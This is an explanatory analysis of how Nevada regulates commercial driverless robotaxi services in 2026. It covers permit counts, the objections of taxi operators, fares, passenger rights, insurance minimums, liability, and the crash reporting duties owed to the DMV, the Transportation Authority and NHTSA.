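Nakamura's headline gives 8,000 vehicles. The article lists the same three figures as the Authority, adds 100 for Zoox's earlier permit, and gives a total of 8,100, but the correct sum is 7,100. OECD's *Nevada Approves Large-Scale Robotaxi Deployment by Tesla, Uber, and Waymo* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, also gives 8,000 for the three companies. Zoox's permit adds only 100, so it can't explain the difference. Somebody may have counted Uber and Aviari separately, at 1,000 vehicles each, or it may just be an addition error that others copied.

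InsideEVs' *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis* wrote of "over 5,000 vehicles", which is true but leaves out a good deal.

Because of this mistake, Nakamura gives 2.3 permitted robotaxis for each of Clark County's 3,530 taxis, when 7,100 permits would make it about 2.0. Both ratios compare existing taxis with robotaxis that mostly aren't there yet, since Waymo launched with a few dozen cars.

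### The taxi and limousine operators' objections

Local taxi companies and the Livery Operators Association, which represents limousine companies, opposed the permits at the hearing. Nakamura reported that their lawyer, Kimberly Maxson-Rushton, warned of "oversaturation of the commercial transportation industry" and "overcrowding of the roadways". The article's arithmetic gives reason for some caution about its details, but the operators could be expected to raise these objections.

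Oversaturation means that too many cars would compete for too few passengers. Each driver would get fewer trips, and some companies might not survive. Nakamura estimates that Clark County's taxi and ride-hailing drivers earn about $630 million a year that robotaxis could put at risk. Most of that total comes from an assumed 15,000 full-time ride-hailing drivers, which according to the article could be half or double the real number. The estimate covers drivers' total earnings, so they would lose that much only if robotaxis took all their work.

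The congestion argument is harder to judge from the size of the fleets. A robotaxi that replaces a taxi trip adds no car to the road while it carries the passenger. Robotaxis add traffic if they drive around empty between bookings, or if cheap rides attract people who would have walked or taken a bus. Human taxi drivers also drive around empty, so the effect of empty driving depends on how much more of it robotaxis would do. The operators don't address this in their quoted remarks.

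Early's forecast was a partial answer to both points, because it meant that Tesla might put only half its permitted cars on the road in the first year. Early said technology would not be the constraint. Even so, 2,500 Teslas and full fleets from Waymo and Aviari would total 4,500 cars, more than the number of taxis in the county.

Uber proposed requiring robotaxis to operate on networks that also use human drivers, and argued that this hybrid model would create jobs overall. The requirement would preserve some work for drivers but wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of vehicles. It would also suit Uber, which already has such a network, much better than Waymo or Tesla. Nakamura reports no reply from Waymo.

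### Whether the Authority could have refused

Under NRS 706B.130, the Authority "shall issue" a permit once it finds that an applicant meets the requirements. These deal with matters such as insurance, vehicles and fares, and none concerns demand, competitors' income or traffic. Chapter 706B therefore does not let the Authority refuse a qualified applicant because there are already enough cars. If the Authority holds a hearing, NAC 706B.300 limits the hearing's purpose to determining whether the applicant meets the requirements.

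Limousine companies face a different process. One applicant on the same agenda as Tesla wanted to run no more than four limousines and had to seek a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which, as its name suggests, involves the public's need for the service. Tesla's request for 5,000 cars carried no such requirement. The operators had reason to feel that the rules were uneven, but chapter 706B forbids the Authority from applying chapter 706, which governs limousines and taxis, to a network company operating under its permit.

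The operators' best legal argument would probably have relied on the Authority's general purpose. The Authority says its responsibilities include fostering "sound economic conditions in motor transportation". That could support an argument for refusing if chapter 706B had told the Authority to consider the public interest, but it is a weak basis for overriding the words "shall issue".

The Authority can request information it needs to understand an application and can attach conditions, but neither amounts to refusing a company that qualifies. It limited Tesla to ten cars in an interim order before the August vote, but the final approval allowed the full 5,000 Tesla had requested.

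The objectors also had limited rights at the hearing. Filing a protest does not make someone a party to the case. Under NAC 706B.580, a protestant may make a statement, while parties may introduce evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Maxson-Rushton could tell the commissioners that 5,000 Teslas were too many but had no right to question Early about the forecast.

A limit based on need would therefore have to come from the legislature. Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the state department that includes the Authority, said in the August announcement that the Authority would evaluate its framework as the companies grew. Sanchez mentioned safety but did not propose a limit on fleets.

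### Conditions before the first paid ride

After the vote, Waymo had to do several things before it could carry passengers under the permit.

Waymo had to give the Authority an affidavit for every car, stating that it complied with chapter 482A and had passed an inspection. The company may inspect the cars itself or hire somebody else to do it, and must repeat the inspection at least once a year. This is another form of self-certification, but it covers individual cars, unlike the DMV's operating certificate. An Ojai with a damaged sensor could fail inspection even if its model is certified.

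Once it has the affidavit, the Authority may issue a decal for the lower right-hand corner of the windscreen. Authority employees can check a car's decal and markings whenever the car is available for bookings, but under NAC 706B.420 they may not use that inspection to check compliance with chapter 482A.

The company also had to file its rates and give the Authority information about its app for review. The review makes sense because the app can show much of what a passenger is entitled to see, including the car's license plate and a fare estimate.

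The commissioners added a requirement that each company give first responders in its service area an emergency contact available 24 hours a day. The announcement doesn't say how quickly the contact must answer or what they must be able to do, such as move a car remotely.

A company must start operating within 120 days of the date of its permit or lose the rights the permit gave it, unless the Authority allows otherwise. Waymo met this deadline by opening on Monday 14 September, according to *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* (Zoltek, 2026). Even counted from the vote, the 120 days would have run until 18 December.

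The 120 days begin when the Authority issues the permit, which it does only after verifying that the company has met the conditions. A company whose inspections take six months would still have the full 120 days afterwards, at least under this rule.

The approvals also limit each company to an operational design domain and a geofence, the boundary within which its cars may carry passengers. The Authority must approve changes to either. If Waymo added downtown Las Vegas between September and October, it would have needed approval first, unless its original geofence included downtown. Nakamura's statement that the approvals had no geographic restrictions beyond the county line is therefore wrong.

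### Variable fares and NAC 706B.435

The Authority's rule NAC 706B.435 forbids a company to charge a "greater, lesser or different compensation" than the rates specified in its application. Waymo said its Denver fares would vary with the time of day and demand. If its Las Vegas fares do the same, they would appear to conflict with this rule.

Suppose a trip between Spring Valley and Allegiant Stadium normally costs $15, and Waymo multiplies the fare by 1.6 when a Raiders game ends, so a passenger going home pays $24. If the filed rate is $15, Waymo has broken the rule by charging more. But if its application described a base fare and a multiplier that rises with demand, $24 is the filed rate at that moment.

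The second reading is better. The same section bars a company from charging more than its filed base rate during an emergency, which would be unnecessary if it could never charge more. The section also lets a company file a new base rate before using it, which would make little sense if the rates in its original application were permanent. And NRS 706B.160 requires a company to disclose "the method by which the amount of a fare is calculated", so the legislature evidently expected some fares to be calculated.

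The rules don't specify how much detail a company has to file and disclose about its pricing method. "Fares vary with demand" barely describes a method, since no passenger could use it to work out a fare. A complete formula would be more useful, but it could be too complicated for most passengers, and the company might consider it a trade secret. An upper limit on the multiplier would be a sensible minimum, because it would let the Authority tell when a fare was higher than the filing allowed.

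Discounts are harder to reconcile with the rules than surge prices. A coupon for a free first ride results in a "lesser" charge, and so do free rides for employees once the company has its permit. NAC 706B.475 allows the Authority to discipline a company that knowingly gives a rebate in violation of the rules. A cautious company would describe such discounts in its rate filing. The Authority can also allow a company to depart from the regulations for good cause.

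During an emergency, as defined by state law, in the area around the stadium, the fare home could not exceed the base rate on file that day, regardless of demand.

### What passengers are entitled to

Before passengers get in, Waymo must disclose its rates and offer a fare estimate. Passengers can decline the estimate, and chapter 706B doesn't make it a maximum. If a road closure lengthens the trip, the chapter doesn't prevent Waymo from charging more than the estimate, as long as the fare follows the filed rates. Waymo must also give passengers the car's license plate number, which helps them find the right car when several identical Ojais are waiting outside a casino.

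Passengers must pay electronically, since the company may not accept cash. A visitor who has only banknotes cannot buy a ride.

After the ride, the company sends an electronic receipt with the start and end points, time, distance and an itemised fare. The Authority's contact details must appear on the company's website or in the app, and also on a placard inside the car or on the receipt, so that passengers know where to complain. The company needs its own complaints system too, but NRS 706B.250 only requires it to be available during normal business hours, so a passenger with a problem at night might have to wait until morning to use it.

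The chapter's rule on wheelchair access doesn't require Waymo to own any accessible cars. Waymo must let passengers indicate that they need one. If it can't provide one, it must direct them to another accessible provider or form of transport, "if available". If none is available, Waymo has no further duty under the rule. It may not charge a passenger more because of a physical disability.

The Authority's rules also adopt three parts of the federal regulations on disability and transport, as they existed on 2 January 2002, wherever those parts apply to a network company.

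NRS 706B.180 also requires a network company to have a policy against discrimination, including by age, and makes no exception for children. A company would have a sensible safety reason for refusing to carry a 15-year-old without an adult, but a parent could argue that the policy must forbid such a refusal. The legislature probably did not intend to require driverless rides for unaccompanied children of any age.

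The privacy rule prohibits a company from disclosing information that identifies a passenger unless the law requires it, the passenger consents, or the company decides that disclosure is necessary to defend its terms of use or investigate a breach of them. If the police asked Waymo, without a court order, who took a particular trip, the first exception might not apply, because the request alone may not create a legal duty to answer. But if the passenger had damaged the car, Waymo could decide for itself that disclosure was necessary under the third exception.

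The rule protects passengers who have received services, but not pedestrians filmed by the car's cameras or people who opened an account and never rode.

### Markings and curb rules

A network company's cars must normally carry its name and a marking such as "AVNC" or "Autonomous Vehicle" in letters at least two inches high and legible from 50 feet away. An approved logo can replace the name, but then "AVNC" must appear at the rear. The initials can help police officers and Authority inspectors tell a commercial robotaxi from a private car, though they will mean nothing to most tourists.

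The curb rules protect taxis and keep loading zones clear. They apply while a car is "on call", meaning available for bookings or carrying out a trip. An on-call car may not stop within 50 feet of a taxi stand unless it is loading, unloading or waiting for a passenger with an accepted booking, or has permission from the Authority's chair. It also may not wait in a passenger loading zone for a possible booking.

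An Ojai that drops off passengers at the Luxor must therefore leave the loading zone if it has no one to pick up there. It can go to a parking lot or keep driving until somebody books it. Driving around clears the curb but adds to the traffic that the taxi operators complained about. The company could also log the car out of its network. These rules would then no longer apply, but ordinary parking law still would.

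NAC 706B.395 bars network companies from soliciting people at the curb who have not already arranged a ride. It lists shouting, waving signs, flashing lights, ringing bells and blowing horns, some of which a driverless car can also do. An Ojai may flash its lights to help a passenger who has booked it find the right car, but not to attract customers from a crowd leaving a concert.

### The annual assessment and tax

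The application fee covers only entry to the market. After a year, a network company starts paying the Authority an annual assessment based on its revenue from the Nevada service.

| Annual Nevada revenue | Assessment | Share of revenue at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $250,000 | $1,000 | 0.4% |
| Up to $500,000 | $6,000 | 1.2% |
| Up to $1 million | $20,000 | 2% |
| Up to $2 million | $50,000 | 2.5% |
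| Up to $4 million | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Up to $8 million | $200,000 | 2.5% |
| Up to $16 million | $400,000 | 2.5% |
| Over $16 million | $800,000 | No upper limit |

The assessment in NAC 706B.440 jumps at each revenue boundary. A company with revenue of exactly $16 million pays $400,000, and one more dollar of revenue raises the assessment to $800,000, or 5 percent of revenue. At $100 million, the assessment is 0.8 percent of revenue, so the largest companies pay a smaller share than most of their smaller competitors.

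Waymo would reach the top band quickly with its full 1,000 cars, since each would need to earn only about $44 a day in fares, compared with about $877 if it ran 50 cars. Waymo must report its first year's revenue within ten days of the permit's anniversary, so its first assessment will come in the late summer or autumn of 2027. It can pay in quarterly instalments.

The Authority may use the assessment only to recover what it spends on regulating network companies, and it must review the amounts every year. If Waymo, Tesla, Aviari and Zoox all reached the top band, together they would owe $3.2 million a year. The Authority would have to lower the amounts if regulating them cost less than that.

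Chapter 706B does not impose an excise tax on fares. Any such tax would come from the state's tax laws and would be separate from the assessment, which pays for regulation. The chapter requires companies to give the Authority whatever information it needs to verify the collection of money they owe the state.

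## Insurance and liability

To get a network company permit from the Authority, a company must show that it has at least $1.5 million in insurance for any crash during a paid trip. When the car is empty and waiting for a booking, Nevada law requires only the minimum for any registered car, $50,000 for all the people injured in a crash. These minimums don't limit what an injured person can win in court.

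### The three requirements

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 485* (2026) requires the owner of every registered car to continuously provide insurance of at least $25,000 for the injury or death of one person in a crash, $50,000 for two or more people, and $20,000 for damage to other people's property. Insurers write this ordinary minimum as 25/50/20. A 2017 act set these amounts, which took effect in July 2018, according to the Nevada Division of Insurance's *Higher minimum vehicle liability requirements*. Because the duty falls on the owner, it applies whether or not the car has a driver.

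NRS 482A.060 requires a company to give the DMV proof of $5 million in insurance or self-insurance before it tests an autonomous vehicle on a public road. The company can instead provide a cash deposit, surety bond or other acceptable security for the same amount. A company that self-insures pays claims from its own money, while a surety bond is another company's promise to pay if the first company fails to perform specified duties. The required amount is the same for any fleet size.

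The Nevada DMV lets a company reach the required $5 million by combining general, vehicle and umbrella liability policies. In addition to the $5 million, it requires every test car to have liability coverage of $25,000 per person and $50,000 per accident for bodily injury, and $20,000 per accident for property damage. If the insurance lapses, the testing certificate and plates become invalid until the company proves it is insured again.

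NRS 706B.300 requires network companies to have $1.5 million in coverage for each crash. This single amount covers injuries, deaths and damage to other people's property, but not damage to the company's own car. The statute allows self-insurance that meets the Authority's criteria. However, Waymo's application had to include an insurance policy, so a company that wanted to self-insure would presumably need the Authority to accept something else instead.

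### When the $1.5 million applies

Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) 706B.300 covers crashes that occur "while providing transportation services", which the statutes define as the period from when the company accepts a request until the last passenger gets out of the vehicle.

The rule for when a trip ends is harder to apply. If a passenger outside the Luxor opens the door into a cyclist, the $1.5 million requirement applies because the passenger is still getting out. If the passenger is already standing on the pavement and the Ojai runs over their foot as it pulls away, the service has ended and only the ordinary minimum applies, unless Waymo has already accepted another request for that car.

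The definition doesn't mention cancelled trips. If a passenger cancels while the car is on its way, nobody disembarks, so on a literal reading the service never ends. The sensible reading is that the service ends when the passenger cancels, but a pedestrian whom the car hit a minute later would have a reason to argue that it hadn't ended.

That pedestrian would also have trouble finding out which requirement applied, because an empty Ojai looks the same with or without a booking, and the booking information is in Waymo's trip records. After a crash involving a human-driven ride-hailing car, Nevada's insurance code requires the ride-hailing company to tell the other parties and their insurers when the driver logged in and out during the 12 hours before and after the crash (Nevada Legislature, 2026). Chapter 706B has no similar rule, so someone hit by a robotaxi might have to sue before learning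 when the company accepted a ride request.

### A $2 million crash at three moments

Suppose an Ojai in Spring Valley turns left across traffic and hits a car with two people in it, and Waymo is entirely at fault. The other driver's injuries come to $1.5 million, the passenger's to $450,000, and the damage to their car to $50,000.

| What the Ojai was doing | Cover the law requires | Amount that cover would pay | Remainder |
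|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, empty, for a request | 25/50/20 | $70,000 | $1,930,000 |
| Driving empty to a pickup | $1.5 million | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| On a test drive, with the $5 million in liability insurance | $5 million plus 25/50/20 | $2,000,000 | None |

In the first case, each injured person gets $25,000 and the owner of the damaged car gets $20,000. The injuries are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that nobody had booked the Ojai in the first.

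The second case assumes that one policy meets both the $1.5 million requirement and the ordinary minimum. Nevada's ride-hailing law explicitly allows this, but chapter 706B doesn't address it. If Waymo needed two separate policies and both paid in full, the remainder would fall to $430,000.

How much the victims of the test-drive crash could recover depends on the kind of security the company chose. The standard bond in the DMV's application form lets an injured person claim against the surety if the company's actions involved fraud or violated chapter 482A or its regulations. A badly judged left turn is not fraud, and it doesn't necessarily violate the chapter. The injured driver could argue that the turn proved the car incapable of obeying traffic law, which would be a violation if a technician was aboard, but one mistake is weak evidence. If the claim on the bond failed, the victims would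 have only the ordinary minimum coverage of $70,000. The $5 million bond limit also applies to all claims combined.

Waymo's employee rides in July 2026 could have fallen under either the highest insurance requirement or the lowest. If the rides were tests, Waymo had to meet the $5 million requirement. If Waymo ran them free of charge in cars with ordinary registration, they were neither tests nor paid trips, and the law required only 25/50/20 coverage, even with an employee in the back seat.

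Waymo would still owe the remainder in each case. The minimums therefore matter most when a company can't pay, for example when a small operator goes bankrupt after one bad crash. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, is very rich, but a parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts.

### What Waymo carries

Waymo may have far more insurance than the law requires, and because it runs fleets in so many cities, its insurance probably also covers cars that are waiting for a booking. The Nevada Transportation Authority's public notice of Waymo's application doesn't give an amount.

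Taxi companies challenged the redactions in Waymo's application. On 27 July, Vaughn Hartung, chairman of the Nevada Transportation Authority, privately compared the redacted application with the full version, and the next day he upheld all the redactions. His order, in the Authority's August meeting papers, describes the withheld material only as proprietary or confidential information, so it is unclear whether it included the insurance details.

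The same order confirmed that past safety performance is not a criterion for a permit, so the Nevada Transportation Authority must check that an applicant has crash insurance but need not check how often its cars have crashed. The Authority's announcement of the August vote also listed insurance among the conditions Waymo had to meet before putting cars into service. If the Authority enforced that condition, Waymo had at least $1.5 million in coverage for each crash on a paid trip when it launched in September.

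### Ride-hailing cars and taxis

Until 2025, Nevada also required $1.5 million in insurance for a trip in a human-driven ride-hailing car. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 523* (2025) cut that to $1 million for claims arising on or after 1 October 2025. It made the same cut for ride-hailing companies' autonomous cars with an employee aboard but did not amend chapter 706B.

| Service | Waiting for a request | From accepting a request to drop-off |
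|---|---|---|
| Driverless car of a network company | 25/50/20 | $1.5 million |
| Ride-hailing car with a human driver | 50/100/25 | $1 million |
| Ride-hailing autonomous car with an employee aboard | $1 million | $1 million |

During a trip, a driverless car now needs 50% more insurance coverage than a human-driven one. The difference arose because legislators lowered the limit for human-driven cars and left the limit for driverless cars unchanged, so it doesn't show that they considered driverless cars more dangerous.

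Between trips, a driverless car needs less insurance than a human-driven ride-hailing car. In the Spring Valley crash, a human-driven car waiting for a request would have needed enough cover to pay $125,000, compared with the Ojai's $70,000. Distinguishing between waiting and working makes sense when people drive their own cars, because they also use them for shopping and school runs, but a robotaxi is on the road only for the company's business.

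Oddly, Motional's cars probably needed much less insurance between trips once they had no human behind the wheel. Its earlier rides, with a human in that seat, seem to have used the ride-hailing rules, which would have required $1 million in cover whenever the cars were operating. When Motional removed the humans in December 2026, the requirement rose to $1.5 million during trips but fell between them to $25,000 per person and $50,000 per accident for injuries, plus $20,000 for property damage.

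The ride-hailing insurance amounts apply to a taxi company only if it also holds a ride-hailing permit. A taxi, like any registered car, needs at least the ordinary minimum. A taxi company that adds driverless cars under the combined permit would need $1.5 million in coverage for a driverless trip.

### Whom an injured person can sue

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually sues the other driver for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Nobody drives the Ojai, so the obvious defendant is Waymo, which developed the driving system and runs the service. The injured person could argue that Waymo was negligent in testing, maintaining or dispatching the car. They could also bring a product liability claim, which requires showing that the car or its software was defective.

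A negligence claim against a human who turned across traffic is fairly simple, because a jury can judge the turn. It is less clear whether a jury can judge an Ojai's turn the same way or whether the injured person must show what was wrong with the software, which could require expensive experts. NRS 482A.200 treats the driving system as performing a driver's physical acts but doesn't specify who pays when the system performs them badly.

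Under a 2021 section of chapter 706A, published by the Nevada Legislature, a company that owns an autonomous car carrying an employee and operates it on a ride-hailing network is liable in tort as if it were a driver. Chapter 706B, which is four years older than that section, has no equivalent. The better view is that the legislature left network companies subject to the ordinary law, because nothing in chapter 706B protects them from it. A defence lawyer could argue instead that the legislature, by leaving out such a rule, chose not to treat them as drivers.

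Assembly Bill 523 protects ride-hailing companies from vicarious liability, so they no longer have to pay for a driver's negligence merely because the driver was working through their app. An injured person can still sue the company for its own negligence. This protection is of little use to Waymo because it covers ride-hailing companies and their human drivers. Waymo is not a ride-hailing company, and its driverless rides have no human driver.

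Others might also be liable, such as a repair contractor who fitted a sensor badly, another driver who caused the crash, or a passenger who opened a door into a cyclist.

Uber's rides in Motional cars are more complicated because the company that takes the booking did not develop the driving system. Uber's subsidiary Aviari holds the permit and must maintain the $1.5 million in coverage, but a jury might find only Motional at fault. In ride-hailing, the insurer must defend and pay for both the ride-hailing company and the owner of a monitored autonomous car, but Chapter 706B doesn't specify whose liability the network company's policy must cover. If Aviari's policy covered only Aviari, it might pay nothing for a crash that was entirely Motional's fault. That would defeat the purpose of requiring insurance for every crash during a trip, so the Authority should check whose liability each policy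 covers when it reviews them.

### What NRS 482A.090 protects

The protection from lawsuits that carmakers sought in 2013 is now in NRS 482A.090. The section, printed in chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, has two parts:

- If a third party converts a car into an autonomous vehicle, the car's original manufacturer is not liable to people injured by a defect that the conversion caused.
- If an unauthorised third party modifies an automated driving system, its original manufacturer or developer is not liable to people injured by a defect that the modification caused.

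Neither protection applies if the defect was already there when the car or system left its original maker.

The Jaguar I-Pace is a fairly clear example of the first part. Jaguar made an ordinary electric car, and Waymo made it autonomous by adding its driving system. Jaguar would not be liable for injuries that resulted from Waymo's equipment interfering with the brakes, but it could be if the brakes were defective when they left Jaguar's factory. This part does not protect Waymo, because Waymo is the third party.

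Zeekr's position is less certain. If Zeekr builds the Ojai for Waymo's driving system, it is harder to argue that Waymo later "converted" an ordinary car. Zeekr could respond that the van cannot drive itself until Waymo's system is installed, so installing it is a conversion.

The second part could protect Waymo if, for example, a thief altered an Ojai's software and the alteration caused a crash. It would not protect Waymo from mistakes by a contractor it had authorised to change the system. A hacking case would be harder to decide, because Waymo could blame the hacker's modification, while the injured person could argue that the real defect was poor security, which was present from the start. If a court accepted that argument, the exception would apply and Waymo would lose its protection.

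Neither part of NRS 482A.090 covers an ordinary mistake by Waymo's unmodified software, so the section would give Waymo no defence for the left turn in Spring Valley.

### Whether $1.5 million is enough

NRS 706B.260 requires the Authority to decide whether the $1.5 million limit is sufficient and report its conclusion by 1 December each year. The report goes to the Legislative Commission, a committee of legislators, in odd-numbered years and to the full legislature in even-numbered years.

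The Authority took no position on the limit in its August 2026 announcement. Its draft order for Aviari required only insurance that met the statutory requirements, although the company planned to use up to 1,000 cars.

Waymo's claims could not have informed the report due on 1 December 2026, because the review relies on companies' crash reports and Waymo's first is due in spring 2027, seven months after it received its permit. The Authority could use those figures in its December 2027 report to the Legislative Commission, but its next report to the full legislature isn't due until December 2028. Unless legislators ask for the figures sooner, they will have no official assessment based on Waymo's Nevada claims during the 2027 session.

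The $1.5 million figure has not changed since 2017, while consumer prices have risen by roughly a third. Assembly Bill 523 lowered the comparable limit for ride-hailing, and network companies could now ask for the same cut. They could reasonably argue that a broken leg costs the same to treat whoever was driving. That argument also supports requiring the same insurance whether or not the car has a booking, as Nevada already does for autonomous ride-hailing cars with an employee aboard.

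## Reporting crashes and other events

Nevada's autonomous-vehicle laws don't require Waymo to tell either state agency promptly when one of its cars crashes with a paying passenger inside. Companies must report crashes to the DMV within 10 business days, but only if they happen during testing. The Authority gets two confidential summaries, the first up to seven months after it issues a company's permit. Companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, within five days, and NHTSA publishes most of what they send.

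### Crashes during testing

NRS 482A.095 requires whoever is responsible for testing an autonomous vehicle to report any crash that involves the testing and causes an injury or more than an estimated $750 in property damage. The report is due to the Nevada DMV within 10 business days, regardless of who was at fault. For example, if another car rear-ends a test Ojai stopped at a red light and breaks a $2,000 sensor, Waymo must report the crash.

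This duty does not extend to commercial service. Waymo would have to tell the DMV about damage to an Ojai with red testing plates, but not about the same damage to one in commercial service.

The distinction between testing and operation is less clear when a company tries out new driving software in cars that carry paying passengers. Chapter 482A doesn't define "testing", and this is a test in the everyday sense. But applying that sense would classify much of a commercial service as testing and also trigger the $5 million insurance requirement. Classifying cars by their plates is more practical and also fits the DMV's separate paperwork for testing and operation.

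The general duty to report road crashes still applies in commercial service, because a network company permit doesn't exempt anyone from the laws on operating a motor vehicle. That duty falls on drivers, and Waymo can count as the driver under Nevada traffic law, so it should have to report crashes itself. It could try to argue under NRS 482A.200 that the duty falls on the driving system, but a vehicle can't complete a crash report. Each report covers only one collision and wouldn't show the DMV how a whole fleet was performing.

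### What the Authority receives

A network company's crash reports to the Authority are much less detailed. Under NRS 706B.260, in the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, the first report covers the company's first six months of operation and is due within seven months of its permit date. The second covers the first 12 months and is due within 13 months of that date. Both include only crashes that happen during transportation services.

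Each report gives the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries or deaths, with the same three figures for property damage. Suppose Waymo has nine crashes in six months and pays $4,000, $6,000 and $200,000 for injuries in three of them. Its report to the Authority would list nine crashes and injury payments from $4,000 to $200,000, with an average of $70,000, but not where the crashes happened, whether Waymo's cars caused them, or whether the $200,000 went to a passenger or a pedestrian.

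These figures are meant to help the Authority review the insurance limit, but they cover only amounts already paid, and large injury claims often take longer than seven months to settle. If the most seriously injured person in those nine crashes was still negotiating with Waymo's insurer, the average would leave out that person's payment even though the count included the crash.

The report deadlines also don't quite match the periods the reports cover. A company's first report covers its first six months of operation but is due seven months after it gets its permit. If the company waited the full 120 days to open, the report would be due about three months before those six months ended. Waymo avoided this problem by opening quickly.

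The section requires only two reports. Waymo started with far fewer vehicles than its cap allows, so its two summaries may cover the period when its fleet is smallest. After that, the Authority would need another basis for demanding crash figures, such as a condition in Waymo's order. It has put a five-day reporting condition on Tesla, but it is unclear whether Waymo's order contains anything similar.

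### The annual report and the company's own records

Network companies must also report on their business by 15 May each year. The Authority's regulations, in Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, a chapter of the administrative code with the same title as the statute, specify the contents:

- a description of the company's services in Nevada;
- the number of trips it arranged there;
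- its revenue band;
- any new products it launched there.

The report covers the previous calendar year and doesn't have to mention crashes. An officer or other authorised person must sign it under oath, which NRS 706B.260 does not require for the crash summaries. The company must supply any missing information within 15 days after the Authority gives notice.

The Authority could use the trip count to work out a rough crash rate, but Waymo's first annual report will cover trips from September to December 2026, while its first crash summary will run until March 2027. A rate per trip would also give a ten-minute ride along the Strip the same weight as a much longer one across the valley.

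The records that a company must keep for at least three years contain better information. They include trip records, vehicle inspections, complaints, and reports of crashes or any "other incident" involving its cars. An "other incident" could include a robotaxi blocking an ambulance without touching it. But the company only has to keep records of incidents that were "reported to the company". If an Ojai scrapes a bollard and only its own sensors register the contact, Waymo could argue that nobody reported it. The wording allows that argument, though it is a weak one, since Waymo owns the car and receives its data.

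The statute and the regulations differ on when the Authority may inspect these records. NAC 706B.430 allows inspections or audits between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on any working day. The statute, NRS 706B.220, allows inspection "only as necessary for the Authority to investigate complaints" and lets companies withhold proprietary information. Because a regulation can't widen a power that the statute limits, Waymo could probably refuse a routine audit of its crash records if nobody had complained.

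A company must also notify the Authority within 30 days of a change in its insurance, address or officers. If it suspends service for more than 48 consecutive hours, it must give notice within 48 hours of the start, so it has to predict before then whether the suspension will last longer. The rule doesn't require a reason, so Waymo could stop its Las Vegas cars for a week to fix a dangerous fault and tell the Authority only that it had suspended service.

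### Waymo's dates and the 2027 legislative session

If Waymo charged passengers from its first day, the Authority issued Waymo's permit between 21 August and 14 September 2026.

| Due | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March to 14 April 2027 | Waymo's crashes and payouts in its first six months | The Authority |
| 15 May 2027 | Waymo's services, trips and revenue band for 2026 | The Authority |
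| 21 September to 14 October 2027 | Waymo's crashes and payouts in its first 12 months | The Authority |
| 1 December 2027 | All companies' crash figures in aggregate, and whether the insurance limit is sufficient | The Legislative Commission |

Nevada's legislature meets in odd-numbered years for up to 120 days, starting on the first Monday in February, so the 2027 session will run from 1 February to 31 May at the latest. Waymo's first crash summary will arrive about halfway through the session, and its annual report about two weeks before the end.

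The crash summaries and annual reports are confidential, and only the Authority's employees may see them, so legislators won't be able to read them. The crash figures can reach legislators through the Authority's yearly report, but only in an aggregated form that doesn't identify any "person". The Authority's rules on confidential information define "person" to include corporations. If that definition applies here, the Authority must combine Waymo's figures with those of Zoox, Tesla and Aviari, and legislators couldn't tell whether one of the four had most of the crashes.

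The Authority's report due on 1 December 2026 had to review the insurance limit and include the crash figures that companies had submitted since the previous report. Companies had probably submitted very few, because those approved in August were months away from their first deadlines. Zoox began charging for rides in August, and if its permit was no more than 120 days old then, its first summary was due in November at the earliest.

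Both of Waymo's summaries should reach the Authority in time for its December 2027 report to the Legislative Commission. The December 2028 report to the full legislature has to include only what companies have submitted since December 2027. Waymo won't have to submit anything in that period, so its crash figures might never appear in a report to the full legislature. An amendment requiring annual crash reports would fix this.

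### The federal reporting order

NHTSA gets most of its information about robotaxi crashes through a standing general order, which applies to the companies named in it. The agency first issued the order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers both testing and commercial service, whether or not the car has a booking.

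A company must report a crash if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash was serious enough. Five outcomes require a report within five calendar days:

- somebody dies;
- somebody goes to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deploys;
- a vehicle needs towing.

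The airbag or the towed vehicle can belong to anyone involved. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be an unverified claim or a news story. Weekends don't extend the deadline.

The company must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if it expects property damage of more than $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. It therefore doesn't need to file a federal report if another car lightly taps a stationary Ojai.

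A crash can count even if the robotaxi touches nothing, but there must be an impact of some kind. If a Waymo Ojai swerves and the driver behind hits a lamp post while avoiding the Ojai, the Ojai is involved because its steering contributed to the impact. The following cases show how this fits with Nevada's rules.

| Event | DMV | Authority | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car taps a test Ojai; $900 in damage, nobody hurt | Within 10 business days | No report | No report |
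| An Ojai with a paying passenger scrapes a bollard; $300 in damage | No report | Included in the next summary | By the 15th of the next month |
| An Ojai with no further booking runs over the foot of a passenger who has just got out | No report | No report | Within five days |
| An Ojai with a paying passenger brakes hard and hurts the passenger but hits nothing | No report | No report | No report |
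| An Ojai with a paying passenger illegally passes a stopped school bus | No report | No report | No report |

A company that fails to report fully or on time faces federal civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, unless the agency renews it. NHTSA has asked to extend its approval to collect the reports, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. If the order lapsed, Nevada would have no equivalent for cars in commercial service.

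### Near misses, school buses and ambulances

The last row of the table is a problem. The federal order doesn't require a report when a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without crashing, even though a child getting off the bus could be hit. In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had worked, because reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued. The inquiry covered nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

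Driverless cars have also driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. In July, NHTSA told developers to present solutions by the end of the month (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). NHTSA can use information about such events and open investigations without a crash, but it can't count on the standing order to learn about them. It has to rely on sources such as complaints, police and school districts.

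The Authority requires a 24-hour contact for first responders, which could help end such a blockage in Las Vegas but would not necessarily lead to a report afterwards.

### A July crash in Las Vegas

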